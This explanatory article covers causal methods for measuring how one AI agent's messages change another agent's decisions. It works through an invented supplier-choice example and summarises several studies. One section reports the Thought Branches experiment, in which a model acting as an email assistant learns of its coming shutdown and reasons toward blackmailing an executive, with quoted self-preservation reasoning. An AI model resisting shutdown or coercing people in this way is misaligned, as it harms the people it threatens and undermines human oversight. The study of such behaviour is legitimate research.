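# Measuring how one AI agent's messages influence another agent's decisions

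## What does it mean for a message to cause another agent's decision?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Developers often connect several agents, so that one agent's output becomes part of another's input. The agents may split up a job, check each other's work, bargain, or debate a question until they agree. Researchers study how much one agent's messages change another's decisions, using ideas from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, and from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

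Reading the transcript is not enough to tell whether one agent's message caused another's decision. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) points out that three agents who agree after a debate may have three separate reasons for their answer, or may have copied one decision from each other. An agent's written reasons don't help much either, because they may not match the computation that produced its answer.

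The example used throughout is invented. A company's buying agent has to choose between two suppliers, X and Y. A partner agent writes to it that X missed two deliveries, and the buyer then orders from Y. The partner is the sender, the agent that wrote the message under study, and the buyer is the receiver, the agent whose decision the message may have influenced. The warning may have caused the buyer to choose Y, but the buyer may have been about to choose Y anyway, perhaps because it was cheaper.

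### How an agent arrives at a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model's tokens become an agent's decision. The agent's software assembles a context, one long sequence of tokens that can include instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and other agents' messages. The model uses this context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder picks one token and appends it to the context, and the process repeats until the text is complete. The software then parses the text into an action, such as an order.

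Hydari and Iqbal describe a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The agent assigns a 64% probability to looking up the order, 20% to escalating the case, 14% to asking for clarification and 2% to denying the request. A decoder that always takes the most likely token looks up the order every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities escalates in about one run out of five. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. Halving the original temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, and doubling it lowers that probability to 45%.

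An agent can read the same transcript twice and decide differently, and this happens often. In an experiment in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), the same request, sent 50 times, produced a fully correct program 18 times. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1), but they agreed less on the arguments, which are the details they filled in for each tool call (0.69). Those models are now old, and most of the variation in arguments did not harm the task. But for a buying agent, the supplier's name is an argument, so a different argument can mean a different decision.

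Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this variation. Thinking Machines' technical post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the rest to how servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the rounding in the arithmetic. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero came out in 80 versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

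To measure influence, we treat an agent's decision as a probability distribution over its options. A buyer that ordered from Y once might do so in 95 runs out of 100, or in 30. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a single sample of a model's written reasoning is not enough to support claims about what caused what.

Researchers often express such probabilities as log-odds, the natural logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. An even choice has log-odds of zero, and a buyer that picks Y 70% of the time has log-odds of 0.85 in favour of Y. Log-odds are useful near the extremes, where a small change in probability can be a large change in the odds. A move from 95% to 99% is only four percentage points, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1, an increase of 1.65 in log-odds.

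Some methods examine what happens inside the model. A model consists of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer for each token. Attention lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens, weighting each by its computed relevance. It is the main route by which the words of a warning can reach the tokens where the buyer writes its choice, though Batra and colleagues also studied a model in which some layers carry information forward without ordinary attention. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from activations, such as which supplier the buyer currently favours. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

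### The message effect

Suppose that a researcher returns the buyer to the moment before the warning and runs it many times in two versions. With the warning in place it chooses Y in 70% of runs. Without the warning it chooses Y in 25%. The message effect is the difference, 45 percentage points. In symbols, with h for the conversation up to that moment, m for the original message and r for whatever stands in its place:

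message effect = P(Y | h, m) − P(Y | h, r)

Statisticians call the two terms potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to the same unit under each treatment. In a medical trial, nobody can observe both for the same patient, so researchers compare groups. With an agent, a researcher can measure both probabilities for the same receiver with the same history, provided they have kept the full context and can still run the same model. The warning multiplied the odds of Y by seven, which is an effect of 1.95 on the log-odds scale.

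The reference message, r, is the message that replaces the original, and the size of the effect depends on it. It can be empty, a neutral line, or a different message with content of its own. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter, in experiments where one model passed internal vectors to another instead of text. On QASC, a set of science questions, the receiver answered 80.8% correctly with the sender's message and 72.6% with none, an effect of 8.2 points. When the receiver instead got a message that the sender had produced for a different question, accuracy fell to 46.8%, which makes the effect 34 points. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes the harm done by the wrong message, so it is good evidence that the receiver responds to content but not of how much the communication helped.

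Comparing a message with no message has a drawback too. Removing the partner's turn may also remove the receiver's chance to reconsider, and agents sometimes change their answers when they reconsider, even without a new message. Batra and colleagues therefore compare debate with a matched control, in which the agents go through the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses.

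### Which cause?

"The partner influenced the buyer" can mean several things, and an experiment that establishes one of them may not establish the others. The clearest account of these meanings comes from political science, where researchers now use chatbots to talk with voters. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) separate the possible causes, and their list applies to the supplier case with little change. They use "policy" to mean the rule that turns the conversation so far into the sender's next message.

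| Possible cause | Comparison in the supplier case | What identifies the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to a condition | Buyers with a "critical" partner against buyers with a "neutral" one | Random assignment |
| The sender's policy | One set-up of the partner (instructions, model, temperature) against another | Random assignment, and a partner that stays the same from one conversation to the next |
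| The opening message | The partner starts with the warning or with a greeting | Random choice of the opening text |
| A message within the conversation | The warning or another message, after the same earlier turns | Random choice of message at that turn, or the assumption that the earlier turns capture everything that affects both message and decision |
| A feature | An alarmed tone against a calm one | Variation in tone that changes nothing else of importance |
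| The whole exchange | One complete conversation against another | The assumption that receivers end up in one or the other as if by chance |

Most experiments randomise the first or second of these, but people want to draw conclusions about the last three. Fresh and Shin illustrate the gap with a study of incivility, in which researchers randomly assign people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and afterwards ask for their views on democratic institutions. The uncivil chatbot is assigned to a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, among others. The therapist soon steers the conversation back to politeness, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Only the troll ends up having an uncivil conversation, because of differences between the two that existed before the study and that probably also affect their views of democracy.

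Random assignment here identifies the average effect of being given the uncivil chatbot, which is the right quantity for someone deciding whether to deploy it. It does not identify the effect of the incivility that people actually encountered. Comparing people who had heated conversations with people who had calm ones would mix the effect of incivility with differences between people who tend to provoke arguments and people who tend to calm them.

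The same confusion can arise with agents. A buyer whose instructions stress reliability will ask its partner about late deliveries, which prompts the warning. But that buyer would also be inclined towards Y without the warning. In a log of many such conversations, warnings and orders from Y would be correlated even if the warnings had no effect.

Fresh and Shin propose randomising the message itself at a given turn. This is comparatively easy with agents, because the researcher can restore one saved history and supply either message. The history is then identical for both messages, and the receiver's character does not affect which one it gets. I don't expect this to solve the problem with features, because nothing in the procedure addresses it. A calmer version of the warning may also be shorter or sound less certain, and rerunning the decision would not show which of those differences affected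 the buyer.

The 45-point effect also applies only to that warning at that point in that conversation. Fresh and Shin observe that a sentence of sympathy can read as sincere after a respectful exchange and as sarcasm after a string of dismissals. Similarly, the effect of the same warning could be quite different after the partner has made two false claims.

### What happens to the later turns

So far, the warning has been the last thing the buyer reads before deciding. Now suppose the conversation continues. The buyer asks which deliveries X missed, the partner names two dates in March, and the buyer remarks that X looks risky before placing the order. A researcher who removes the warning has to decide how to handle these later turns.

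One option is to leave the later messages as they were and look only at the final decision. This gives the fixed-history effect. In the example it would probably be small, since the dates and the remark still convey the bad news. The edited transcript would also be odd, because the buyer would ask about missed deliveries that nobody had mentioned. Mahale quantifies this problem in a synthetic chain of four steps. One step retrieves a value, another is a tool call that copies that value with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it, and the other two are idle. If the retrieved value is changed but the tool call keeps its recorded value, the system would have produced the resulting combination only one time in ten, so an estimate based on such combinations describes situations that rarely arise.

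The alternative is to generate every later turn afresh, which gives the regenerated effect. The change can then spread to later turns. For example, the buyer may never ask about deliveries, or the partner may bring them up later. Fresh and Shin's effect of a message within a conversation is a regenerated effect. They describe it as "holding history fixed", but this refers only to the turns before the message, and the later turns can differ. Shah (2026) formalizes the idea in *Causal Agent Replay* by treating an agent's run as a causal model in which each step depends on the steps before it and on chance. Shah changes one step and has the agent decide every later step again. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes.

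Comparing reruns with the single recorded run can make an early step seem important just because every turn after it was resampled. Shah identified this problem and Mahale made it precise. In Mahale's chain, the first idle step gets an effect of −0.50, the same as the retrieval that decides the outcome. Shah names as the cause the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. For a message effect, a simpler solution is to regenerate the later turns under the original message too and compare the two distributions, which makes the idle step's effect disappear.

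Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran only the model's side of conversations between a model and a simulated user. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's recorded messages, and let the model write its later replies again. In 63.7% of 237 conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the final result, though most individual replacements changed nothing. Because they had selected conversations that had gone badly, some of which would improve on any second attempt, they also reran a subset without edits. The edits improved results more than rerunning alone did. This design leaves out anything the user would have said differently. That omission could matter a good deal between two agents, because most of the influence may occur through changes in the other agent's replies.

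The gap between the two effects can be large. In Mahale's chain, half of the retrieval's effect reaches the outcome directly and half goes through the tool call, so a fixed-history measurement captures only the direct half. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) reports a related result for search agents, where how useful a document looks on its own does not predict how removing it affects the rest of the search. Which effect to measure depends on the question. Keeping the history fixed tests whether the buyer was still responding to the words of the warning when it placed the order, while regenerating the later turns tests what would have happened if the partner had kept quiet.

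### From the average to the single case

A message effect describes many runs, but after an order has gone wrong, people usually want to know whether a particular warning caused a particular decision. They can't quite determine that from the 45-point effect.

Suppose the buyer chooses Y in 70 of 100 runs with the warning and in 25 of 100 runs without it. At most 25 of the 70 would have ended in Y anyway, so the warning made the difference in at least 45. It could have made the difference in all 70 if the 25 runs that end in Y without the warning are ones in which the warning pushes the buyer towards X, perhaps because the buyer distrusts the partner. The probability that the warning was decisive in a given run that ended in Y is therefore between 64% and 100%, and more reruns of the same kind will not narrow this range.

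For a language model, the natural meaning of "the same run without the warning" is a run with the same random draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a sampler that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The researcher keeps those random numbers, changes the context and generates again. Under this scheme, a token that was picked the first time is picked again if its odds against every rival have improved, a property called stability. If the buyer's choice came down to a single token, a run that ended in X despite the warning would also end in X without it. The warning could then never push the buyer towards X, and the answer would be exactly 45 out of 70, or 64%.

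That precision comes from the assumed sampling scheme. Other schemes can give the same 70% and 25% but different results for the individual run, and no experiment on the outputs alone can distinguish them. The random numbers may also be missing. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) partly solves this by drawing random numbers consistent with the recorded text, but it requires the model's scores for each token, which an outsider may not be able to get.

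Even when a rerun uses the original random numbers, an effect of zero doesn't always mean that a step had no influence. In Mahale's reruns, idle steps correctly show an effect of exactly zero, but the decisive retrieval does too in about one run out of ten. In those runs, the tool call reverses the retrieved value, so changing the retrieval raises the outcome along one path and lowers it by the same amount along the other. The exact cancellation depends on the two paths having equal weight, and Mahale has shown it only on the synthetic chain, not in a live model. A more ordinary reason for a zero is that a second partner had sent the same warning, so either message would have been enough.

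Researchers measure influence in three broad ways. The most direct is the counterfactual reroll, in which they go back to a point in the conversation, change or resample a message, and generate what follows many times. In activation patching, they copy the receiver's activations from one run into another to see whether its decision changes accordingly. The third way is to calculate an influence estimate, a single number such as a fitted weight, from the agents' action probabilities or from logs. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the network of who is exposed to whose messages from the network of who actually influences whom. This distinction matters most for influence estimates. A log can record exposure directly, but researchers have to infer influence.

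## How is a message's effect measured by rerunning the conversation?

In a counterfactual reroll, a researcher restores the conversation to the moment before the message and chooses a reference message to compare it with. The researcher then lets the agents continue many times from each of the two messages, and scores and compares the receiver's decisions. Each step involves choices, some of which change the measured effect.

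### Restoring the conversation

A saved transcript may be enough to restart a buyer that has only read and written text. But an agent that uses tools also changes things outside the transcript. It may have written files, reserved stock or spent part of a budget. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes the state of this environment, the state of the running program and the history the agent can see. A reroll should change the history and keep everything else as it was.

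A saved copy can look perfect and still leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, and continued each saved copy with a fixed script instead of a language model. Five copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed. Once the researchers also restored that position, every copy matched the original.

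Exact agreement matters when a researcher wants to know what this particular run would have done. For an average effect, the reruns only need the same distribution of outcomes as the original process. In the experiment, all five copies got the same random numbers, so a hundred reruns made this way would repeat the same tool failures a hundred times. To estimate an average, a researcher should give each rerun its own random numbers.

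The model's internal state can also differ. A rerun usually sends the transcript back as a new prompt, so the model recomputes activations it had stored while writing the original, and rounding can make the new ones slightly different. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this by substituting another token where the model was close to undecided and comparing the final answers. Re-feeding the text changed the token's estimated effect 14 to 28 percentage points more often than resuming again from the saved internal state. Even two resumptions from the same saved state disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, describe the error from re-feeding as close to zero on average, so most of it should cancel out over many runs, but it is a serious problem for anyone who reruns only once.

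The researcher also has to decide how far back to restart the conversation. Suppose the partner flagged X in a shared database and also sent the warning. If the researcher deletes only the warning, the buyer can still find the flag, with nothing in the conversation to explain it. To measure the effect of everything the partner did, the researcher has to restart from before the flag.

### Comparing the decisions

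If the decision is an order, a short program can extract the supplier's name. Researchers usually ask another model to classify free-text decisions, and that model's mistakes become part of the measured effect.

With 100 runs of each version, the warning's 45-point effect comes from 70 orders from Y against 25. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the whole experiment, is

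√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 0.063

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 33 to 57 points. With only 20 runs of each version, the same percentages would give an interval from 17 to 73 points. To halve the width, the researcher needs four times as many runs.

Small effects therefore take many runs to measure. If the buyer chooses Y about half the time in both versions, 100 runs of each give a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way on the difference between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, a researcher would need nearly 1,600 runs of each version.

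The interval also covers only the random variation between reruns of one conversation. Another thousand reruns would estimate this warning's effect on this buyer very precisely, but would give no information about other conversations. To estimate an average effect over many conversations, the researcher has to treat each conversation as one unit when calculating the interval.

A difference in percentages works well for two options. If the buyer could choose among six suppliers, a researcher might instead compare the whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each option, this takes the logarithm of its probability in one distribution divided by its probability in the other, and then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities. From the distribution without the warning to the distribution with it, the result is

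0.25 × ln(0.25/0.70) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.30) ≈ 0.43 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose that someone sees a series of orders made without the warning and has to work out which version produced them. Each order adds 0.43 on average to the log-odds in favour of the right answer, so after about seven orders the odds would typically be 20 to 1.

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first (swapping them gives 0.45), and it doesn't show whether the warning made Y more or less likely. It is also never negative, so chance differences always push it up. With 100 runs of each version and two options, a message with no effect would still give about 0.01 nats on average.

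When researchers test many messages and pick out the ones with the largest effects, they introduce another error, because some of those effects will be large by luck. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Wrong but Useful*. Five agents each proposed a solution to a science or maths problem, and a sixth, the integrator, read the proposals and answered. The researchers reran the integrator with and without each proposal. With one of the two models they tested, they found 73 proposals that had the wrong answer but seemed to help the integrator get the right one. They then ran 20 fresh tests of each. Only 34 of the 73 passed, and they expected at most 11 to 21 of those 34 to be false positives. The average effect was about a third of the original estimate. A researcher who finds one influential message among fifty should therefore measure its effect again with new runs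 before reporting how large it is.

### What to put in the message's place

In the supplier example, the main options for the reference message are:

| Replacement | What the buyer reads instead of the warning | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The warning against no message at all |
| Neutral filler | A line of similar length with no news about suppliers | The content of the warning, with its length and position roughly the same |
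| Shuffled text | The words of the warning in random order | The meaning of the sentence, beyond the words in it |
| Handwritten edit | A version that the researcher wrote, such as "X missed one delivery" | One chosen change |
| Fresh sample | Another message that the partner writes at the same point | This warning against what the partner usually says |

Deleting a message and replacing it with neutral filler can give different results. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods for wrong proposals that had helped in earlier runs. In new runs, keeping the proposal raised the integrator's success rate by 25.5 points compared with deleting it (interval 14 to 37), and by 20.0 points compared with neutral text of the same number of words (interval 8 to 32). The 5.5-point difference came from having some text in that position. The intervals are wide, so this split is rough, but most of the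 benefit seems to have come from the proposal's content. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between an empty message and a fixed placeholder in a team of three agents solving maths problems. The choice may still matter for another pair of agents, and it is easy enough to run both.

Neither replacement is a substitute for a matched control. A buyer that reads the shuffled warning "deliveries two X missed" can probably guess what happened, so a shuffled warning that works nearly as well as the original doesn't show that the buyer ignored the meaning. A garbled message might also make the buyer trust the partner less.

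Handwritten edits let a researcher test one specific change. *CausalFlow* (2026) automates the editing for failed runs. A language model writes several minimal corrections to a step, the system reruns everything after that step, and the step counts as responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success. This test can wrongly flag a step when outcomes vary by chance. If an unedited rerun would succeed a quarter of the time, five corrections that do nothing would still produce at least one success 76% of the time. Researchers therefore need to compare the edited runs with unedited ones.

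A fresh sample from the partner is the most natural replacement, but it can hide the effect of a message that the partner nearly always sends. Suppose the partner would include the warning in 80% of fresh samples. The buyer would then choose Y in about 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 61% of runs, so the warning's effect would be only 9 points. This correctly measures how much it mattered that the partner happened to send this message and not another. To measure the effect of the warning's content, the researcher has to keep only the samples without a warning. The effect is then about 45 points again, if those messages affect the buyer no more than silence does.

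### Resampling a model's own reasoning

Researchers call a replacement on-policy if the author could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. The most detailed comparison of the two is in *Thought Branches*, where Macar and colleagues studied the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers, with no other agent involved.

In their main scenario, a model works as an email assistant at a company. It learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail. They went back to each sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers measured a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the outcomes of runs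 where the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point and the outcomes of runs that kept the original sentence.

A weakness of this measure is that a model often returns to an idea a few sentences after the researcher removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for the later sentence closest in meaning to the one they had removed. If it was close enough, they resampled from there, and they repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared. They called the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only the runs in which the idea never reappeared.

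Every kind of sentence looked about equally important on the simple measure, but sentences that laid out a plan looked more important than the others on the corrected one. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence gave a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. That is less than chance alone would typically produce with 100 runs of each version. The researchers present this as a null finding and do not claim that the models lacked such a motive, since a model could represent one internally without writing it down.

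The researchers also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting a sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. These off-policy sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail. To get on-policy sentences, they let the model continue from the same point many times and kept the sentences that had the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated blackmail.

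The immediate effect on the reasoning differed less. The model changed its plan after 67% of on-policy insertions and 62% to 65% of off-policy ones, although it ignored 11% of the on-policy insertions and 25% to 28% of the off-policy ones.

Sentences the same model wrote in a different run did no better than handwritten ones, so writing style doesn't explain the gap. Fit with the context probably explains much of it, but the on-policy sentences may also have been more specific. One of them, "However, that's speculative", dismisses the idea the model just wrote, while a handwritten one, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could refer to anything.

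The advantage of on-policy text also depended on the task. On maths problems, the model ignored 32% of on-policy insertions but only 9% of handwritten ones, although on-policy insertions still had a slightly larger average effect (3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale).

In a further experiment, Macar and colleagues used transplant resampling, the textual counterpart of activation patching, to trace how an outside influence enters the reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a piece of reasoning that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first sentence of the reasoning, and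 let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually as more of the reasoning was pasted in, and no single sentence was responsible. The hint had biased many small choices, including whether to stop and reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

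### From a model's own reasoning to a partner's message

Only some of these lessons apply, because the buyer did not write the partner's warning. Measuring the warning's effect still takes many runs, since the buyer's decision is just as random no matter who wrote the text before it.

The weakness of off-policy edits may not carry over to messages between agents. A handwritten sentence in the middle of a model's reasoning is out of place because the model would not have written it. But the receiving agent is used to reading text from others, so a handwritten message only has to be something a partner might send. Models seem to treat the two kinds of text differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims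 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The effect of a sentence in a model's own reasoning is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same words from a partner.

Experiments with people's messages to an AI assistant provide more direct evidence. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied people who solved puzzles in the board game Othello with an AI coach. People who asked for the solution tended to get it, and people who asked about a move they had just made tended to get a description of the board. These were only correlations, so the researchers had a language model rewrite real messages from the conversations. For example, "what is the best move then?" became "is a7 the best move then?" They kept the earlier conversation, the board and the assistant the same and compared the replies to the two versions.

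Rewriting a question about a particular move as a request for the solution raised the share of replies that gave the best move from 46% to 94%, across 149 pairs of messages. The opposite rewrite lowered it from 94% to 74%. Rewriting a question about the next move as one about the previous move raised the share of replies that described the board from 16% to 94%, across 32 pairs. So an outsider's rewrite of a message that the receiver reads can have a very large effect. But asking an assistant for something is close to giving it an instruction. A warning that the buyer can weigh against price may well have less effect.

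Li and colleagues repeated the test with four assistant models. Every model shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts:

| Assistant | Replies giving the best move, before and after the rewrite | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33% to 88% | +55 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% to 94% | +48 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% to 28% | +25 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% to 33% | +18 | 1.0 |

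The researchers attribute the spread to each model's existing habits, which limit how much a rewrite can change its replies. The log-odds, calculated here from their percentages, support this explanation for Gemma but not for Claude Sonnet 5. Gemma's shift on that scale is about as large as those of the two GPT models, though its starting figure rests on a single reply out of 40. Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have responded less to the rewrite.

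Unlike a reroll, which compares one message many times, this design compares many messages once each. It shows how a type of change affects replies on average, but not the effect of any single message. Some of the rewrites also changed more than they were meant to. For example, "What would you recommend now?" became "How did b7 turn out?", which changed the topic as well as whether the question was about the past or the future. The researchers claim a causal effect only on the assistant's next reply, so they measured a fixed-history effect.

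To go further, they would have needed the person to continue the conversation. They tried simulating whole conversations with language models as the players, but the simulated players differed from the real ones. The assistant was less likely to give real players the answer when they thought aloud, but more likely to give it to simulated players when they did. Experiments on two AI agents avoid this problem because the researcher can rerun the actual partner.

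Resilience also carries over, in a modified form. If a researcher deletes the warning and regenerates the conversation, the partner may mention the missed deliveries two turns later, or the buyer may find them in its own records. Counting how many deletions it takes to keep the buyer from learning about them would show how robustly the information reaches the buyer. A small effect from a single deletion could mean either that the information doesn't affect the buyer's decision or that the buyer learns it anyway.

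Transplant resampling needs little adaptation to measure a message's effect. The researcher would let the buyer read the warning and reason about it, then paste part of that reasoning into a conversation without the warning. If the buyer still chooses Y, the warning's influence has passed into the buyer's written reasoning. The researcher must be able to see that reasoning and restart it partway through.

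### Crediting a message within a team

Developers who train teams of agents face a similar problem because they want to reward the messages that helped. They usually train a second model, a critic, to predict each message's value. Chen and colleagues propose a method called C3, which instead runs the conversation with alternative messages.

C3 relies on the condition in its paper's title, that the trace is the state. Every agent must read only what the trace (the full record of the run) contains, so that restoring the trace restores everything that affects what happens next. The trace must therefore include tool results, memory and decisions about who speaks next. If a component is random, the researcher can redraw it, which adds noise but no systematic error. The method offers no guarantee if something relevant, such as a change in an outside database, is neither in the trace nor possible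 to redraw.

At a given point in the trace, C3 samples several alternative messages from the agent whose turn it is. It continues the run from each alternative a few times, with all the later agents responding afresh, and averages the final rewards. The credit for a message is its own average minus the average for the other alternatives:

credit of message j = (average reward after j) − (average reward after the other messages)

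In the supplier example, let the reward be 1 if the buyer orders from Y and 0 otherwise. Suppose the partner's four sampled messages are the warning, which leads to Y in 70% of runs, and three others, which lead to Y in 25%, 30% and 35%. The other three average 30%, so the warning gets a credit of 40 percentage points. Statisticians call this average a leave-one-out baseline because it leaves out the message under study. Including the warning would have raised the baseline to 40% and reduced the credit to 30 points.

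C3 therefore compares a message with the partner's usual behaviour, as with the fresh samples above. Chen and colleagues contrast this with deleting an agent's message, which measures the value of having the agent there at all. Deletion changes the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount. This keeps their ranking intact but distorts comparisons between different points in a conversation, and extra runs don't reduce the distortion.

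The noise in the credits was tested with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths problems. With n alternative messages and c continuations of each, the variance of a credit should be (σ²/c) × n/(n − 1), where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. In six teams with 2 to 10 turns, the observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance.

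Even so, the credits were much less reliable in some teams than in others. The researchers split the continuations into two halves, ranked the alternatives using each half, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the first message mattered less in the longer chains. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restated the problem, so its alternative messages led to nearly the same results, leaving almost no differences to rank.

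On the two-agent chain, C3 ranked the alternatives more accurately than a critic trained on the same data, judged against a standard based on 16 fresh continuations of each alternative. C3's ranking, from 4 continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with this standard, compared with 0.29 for the critic's. Two such standards had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the level of agreement between them. The team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on one set of maths problems, against 74.5% with the best competing method. On the other three sets, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

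These results support running alternatives rather than predicting their value, at least for small teams working on tasks with a clear right answer. But a number of reruns that is enough for training can be far too small to judge one message. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, the formula gives a standard error of about 26 points for the supplier warning. That error is acceptable in training because training averages over thousands of messages.

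A reroll takes more computation when more of the conversation comes after the message. Measuring the regenerated effect of every message in a 20-message conversation, with 100 runs of each version, would require the agents to write about 38,000 new messages. C3 reduces the number of new messages by sharing the beginning of a run between alternatives. For example, with two agents, generating two first messages and four replies to each takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs would take 16. In one training comparison, C3 used 37% fewer tokens than a method with a critic.

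Macar and colleagues reduced the computation in another way in an experiment on job applications. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning about each résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings to get the average effect of each kind. A company with many logged conversations could do the same for kinds of message, such as warnings about late deliveries, and use the full reroll only for the cases that matter most.

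### What would this run have done?

A researcher can ask what the buyer would have done in the same run without the warning by reusing the sampling noise, the random numbers that the sampler added to the tokens' scores. Sharing noise between the two versions can also make the estimate of the average effect more precise, a technique known in simulation research as common random numbers. If the buyer's choice came down to a single token and the warning could only push it towards Y, 100 pairs of runs with shared noise would narrow the interval from 33–57 points to about 35–55. The gain is probably smaller when the buyer writes a page of reasoning first, because the two texts soon diverge and the same random numbers then apply to unrelated words.

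Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, raise a more basic objection. If the model picked a certain token, the random number for that token was probably high, so reusing the noise makes the same token more likely in the new context, whatever it means there. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Because the agent hid from the bear, reusing the noise makes it more likely to face the lion. The same could happen to the buyer if the partner's message numbered the suppliers and the replacement numbered them in a different order.

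Their alternative carries over the meaning of the action. The researcher first defines a category, such as whether the action is cautious, and infers the noise behind the category that occurred. The researcher then uses this noise to work out how likely each category is in the new context, and adjusts the probabilities of the possible actions to match. Suppose the agent would normally face the lion half the time and choose one of two cautious options in 30% and 20% of runs. If the inferred chance of caution in the bear scene is 90%, the cautious options rise to 54% and 36%, and facing the lion falls to 10%. The method needs only samples from the model, not its internal scores.

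Pona and colleagues tested their method on small, older models. In one experiment, they altered GPT-2 XL so that it would write biographies of women instead of men, and asked what each existing biography would have become. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with shared token noise. In another experiment, they changed a word in a prompt, and the emotion in the text that followed changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with shared token noise.

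These figures show that the method keeps the chosen category stable, as designed, but not that it gives the right answer about a single run, because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened in that run. Pona and colleagues prove that, averaged over the noise, their method gives the same probabilities as ordinary reruns, so the 45-point effect would stay the same and only the division into individual cases would change.

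That division depends on which category the researcher chooses. If the category is "which supplier", a buyer that ordered from Y after the warning is more likely than average to order from Y without it. If the category is "cautious or not", the same buyer would tend to be cautious in both cases, and without any news of missed deliveries the cautious choice might be to stay with X. Reruns can't determine which category is right, so anyone who reports what would have happened in a single run without the message has to defend that choice separately.

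## How much of a change of mind comes from the partner, and from what in its message?

Suppose the buying agent first chooses X, then reads its partner's warning and orders from Y. The partner may not have caused the switch, because the buyer also got a second chance to think. The warning also added new text to the buyer's context, gave it a reason to avoid X, and carried a label showing who wrote it. Any of these may have contributed, and researchers separate them by comparing the original message with reference conditions that each lack one of them.

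### Agents also change their answers alone

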